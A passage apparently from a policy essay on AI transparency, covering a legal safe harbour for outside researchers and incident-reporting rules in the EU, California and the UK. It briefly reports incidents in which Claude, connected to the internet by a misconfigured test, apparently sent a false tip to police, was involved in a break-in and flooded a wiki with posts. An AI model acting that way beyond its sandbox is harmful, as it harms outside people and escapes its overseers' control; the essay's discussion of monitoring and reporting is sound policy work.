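Metaxa and Engler want legislators to create a safe harbour, meaning a legal guarantee that researchers who follow certain rules won't face such claims. They also want universities to be ready to defend their staff. They argue that researchers can't rely on companies' goodwill, because giving access makes it easier for people to criticise the companies publicly, and they cite a Stanford index that shows AI companies have become less transparent.

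Providers can reasonably object that an attacker could pose as a researcher. A request for help with a weapon looks the same whoever sends it, and a company that must tolerate such requests from anyone will find it harder to ban dangerous users. A narrow safe harbour could avoid most of this problem by automatically protecting low-volume tests that use harmless questions and requiring registration for tests that use dangerous ones. It would also have to protect researchers' accounts, because a company can stop a researcher's monitoring by closing the account, without going to court.

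### Incident reporting

Changelogs and logprobs would not have exposed the Philadelphia tip, which stayed unexplained for 81 days until Anthropic told the police. In a case like this, outsiders depend on the company to find and report the incident.

The law already requires some reporting. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. They have 24 hours to inform an authority if there is an imminent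 risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports.

These laws cover less than an outside monitor would want. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder or thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki probably wouldn't qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. This may encourage companies to report more candidly, but it keeps researchers from comparing a company's account with a website's logs.

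The United Kingdom has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026 the prime minister committed the country to working towards standards that ensure "appropriate transparency" for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop these practices with industry and is not seeking to impose requirements.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company discover it sooner. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 break-in until August or later, so a 15-day limit would have expired more than seven months after the event. Such a deadline could also discourage companies from looking. A better rule would also require them to search their logs regularly and state how much they had searched, as Anthropic did voluntarily in September.

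Reports would be most useful if they reached other companies and website owners quickly. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. An early warning would have given anyone else using that partner's tests a reason to check their own connections.
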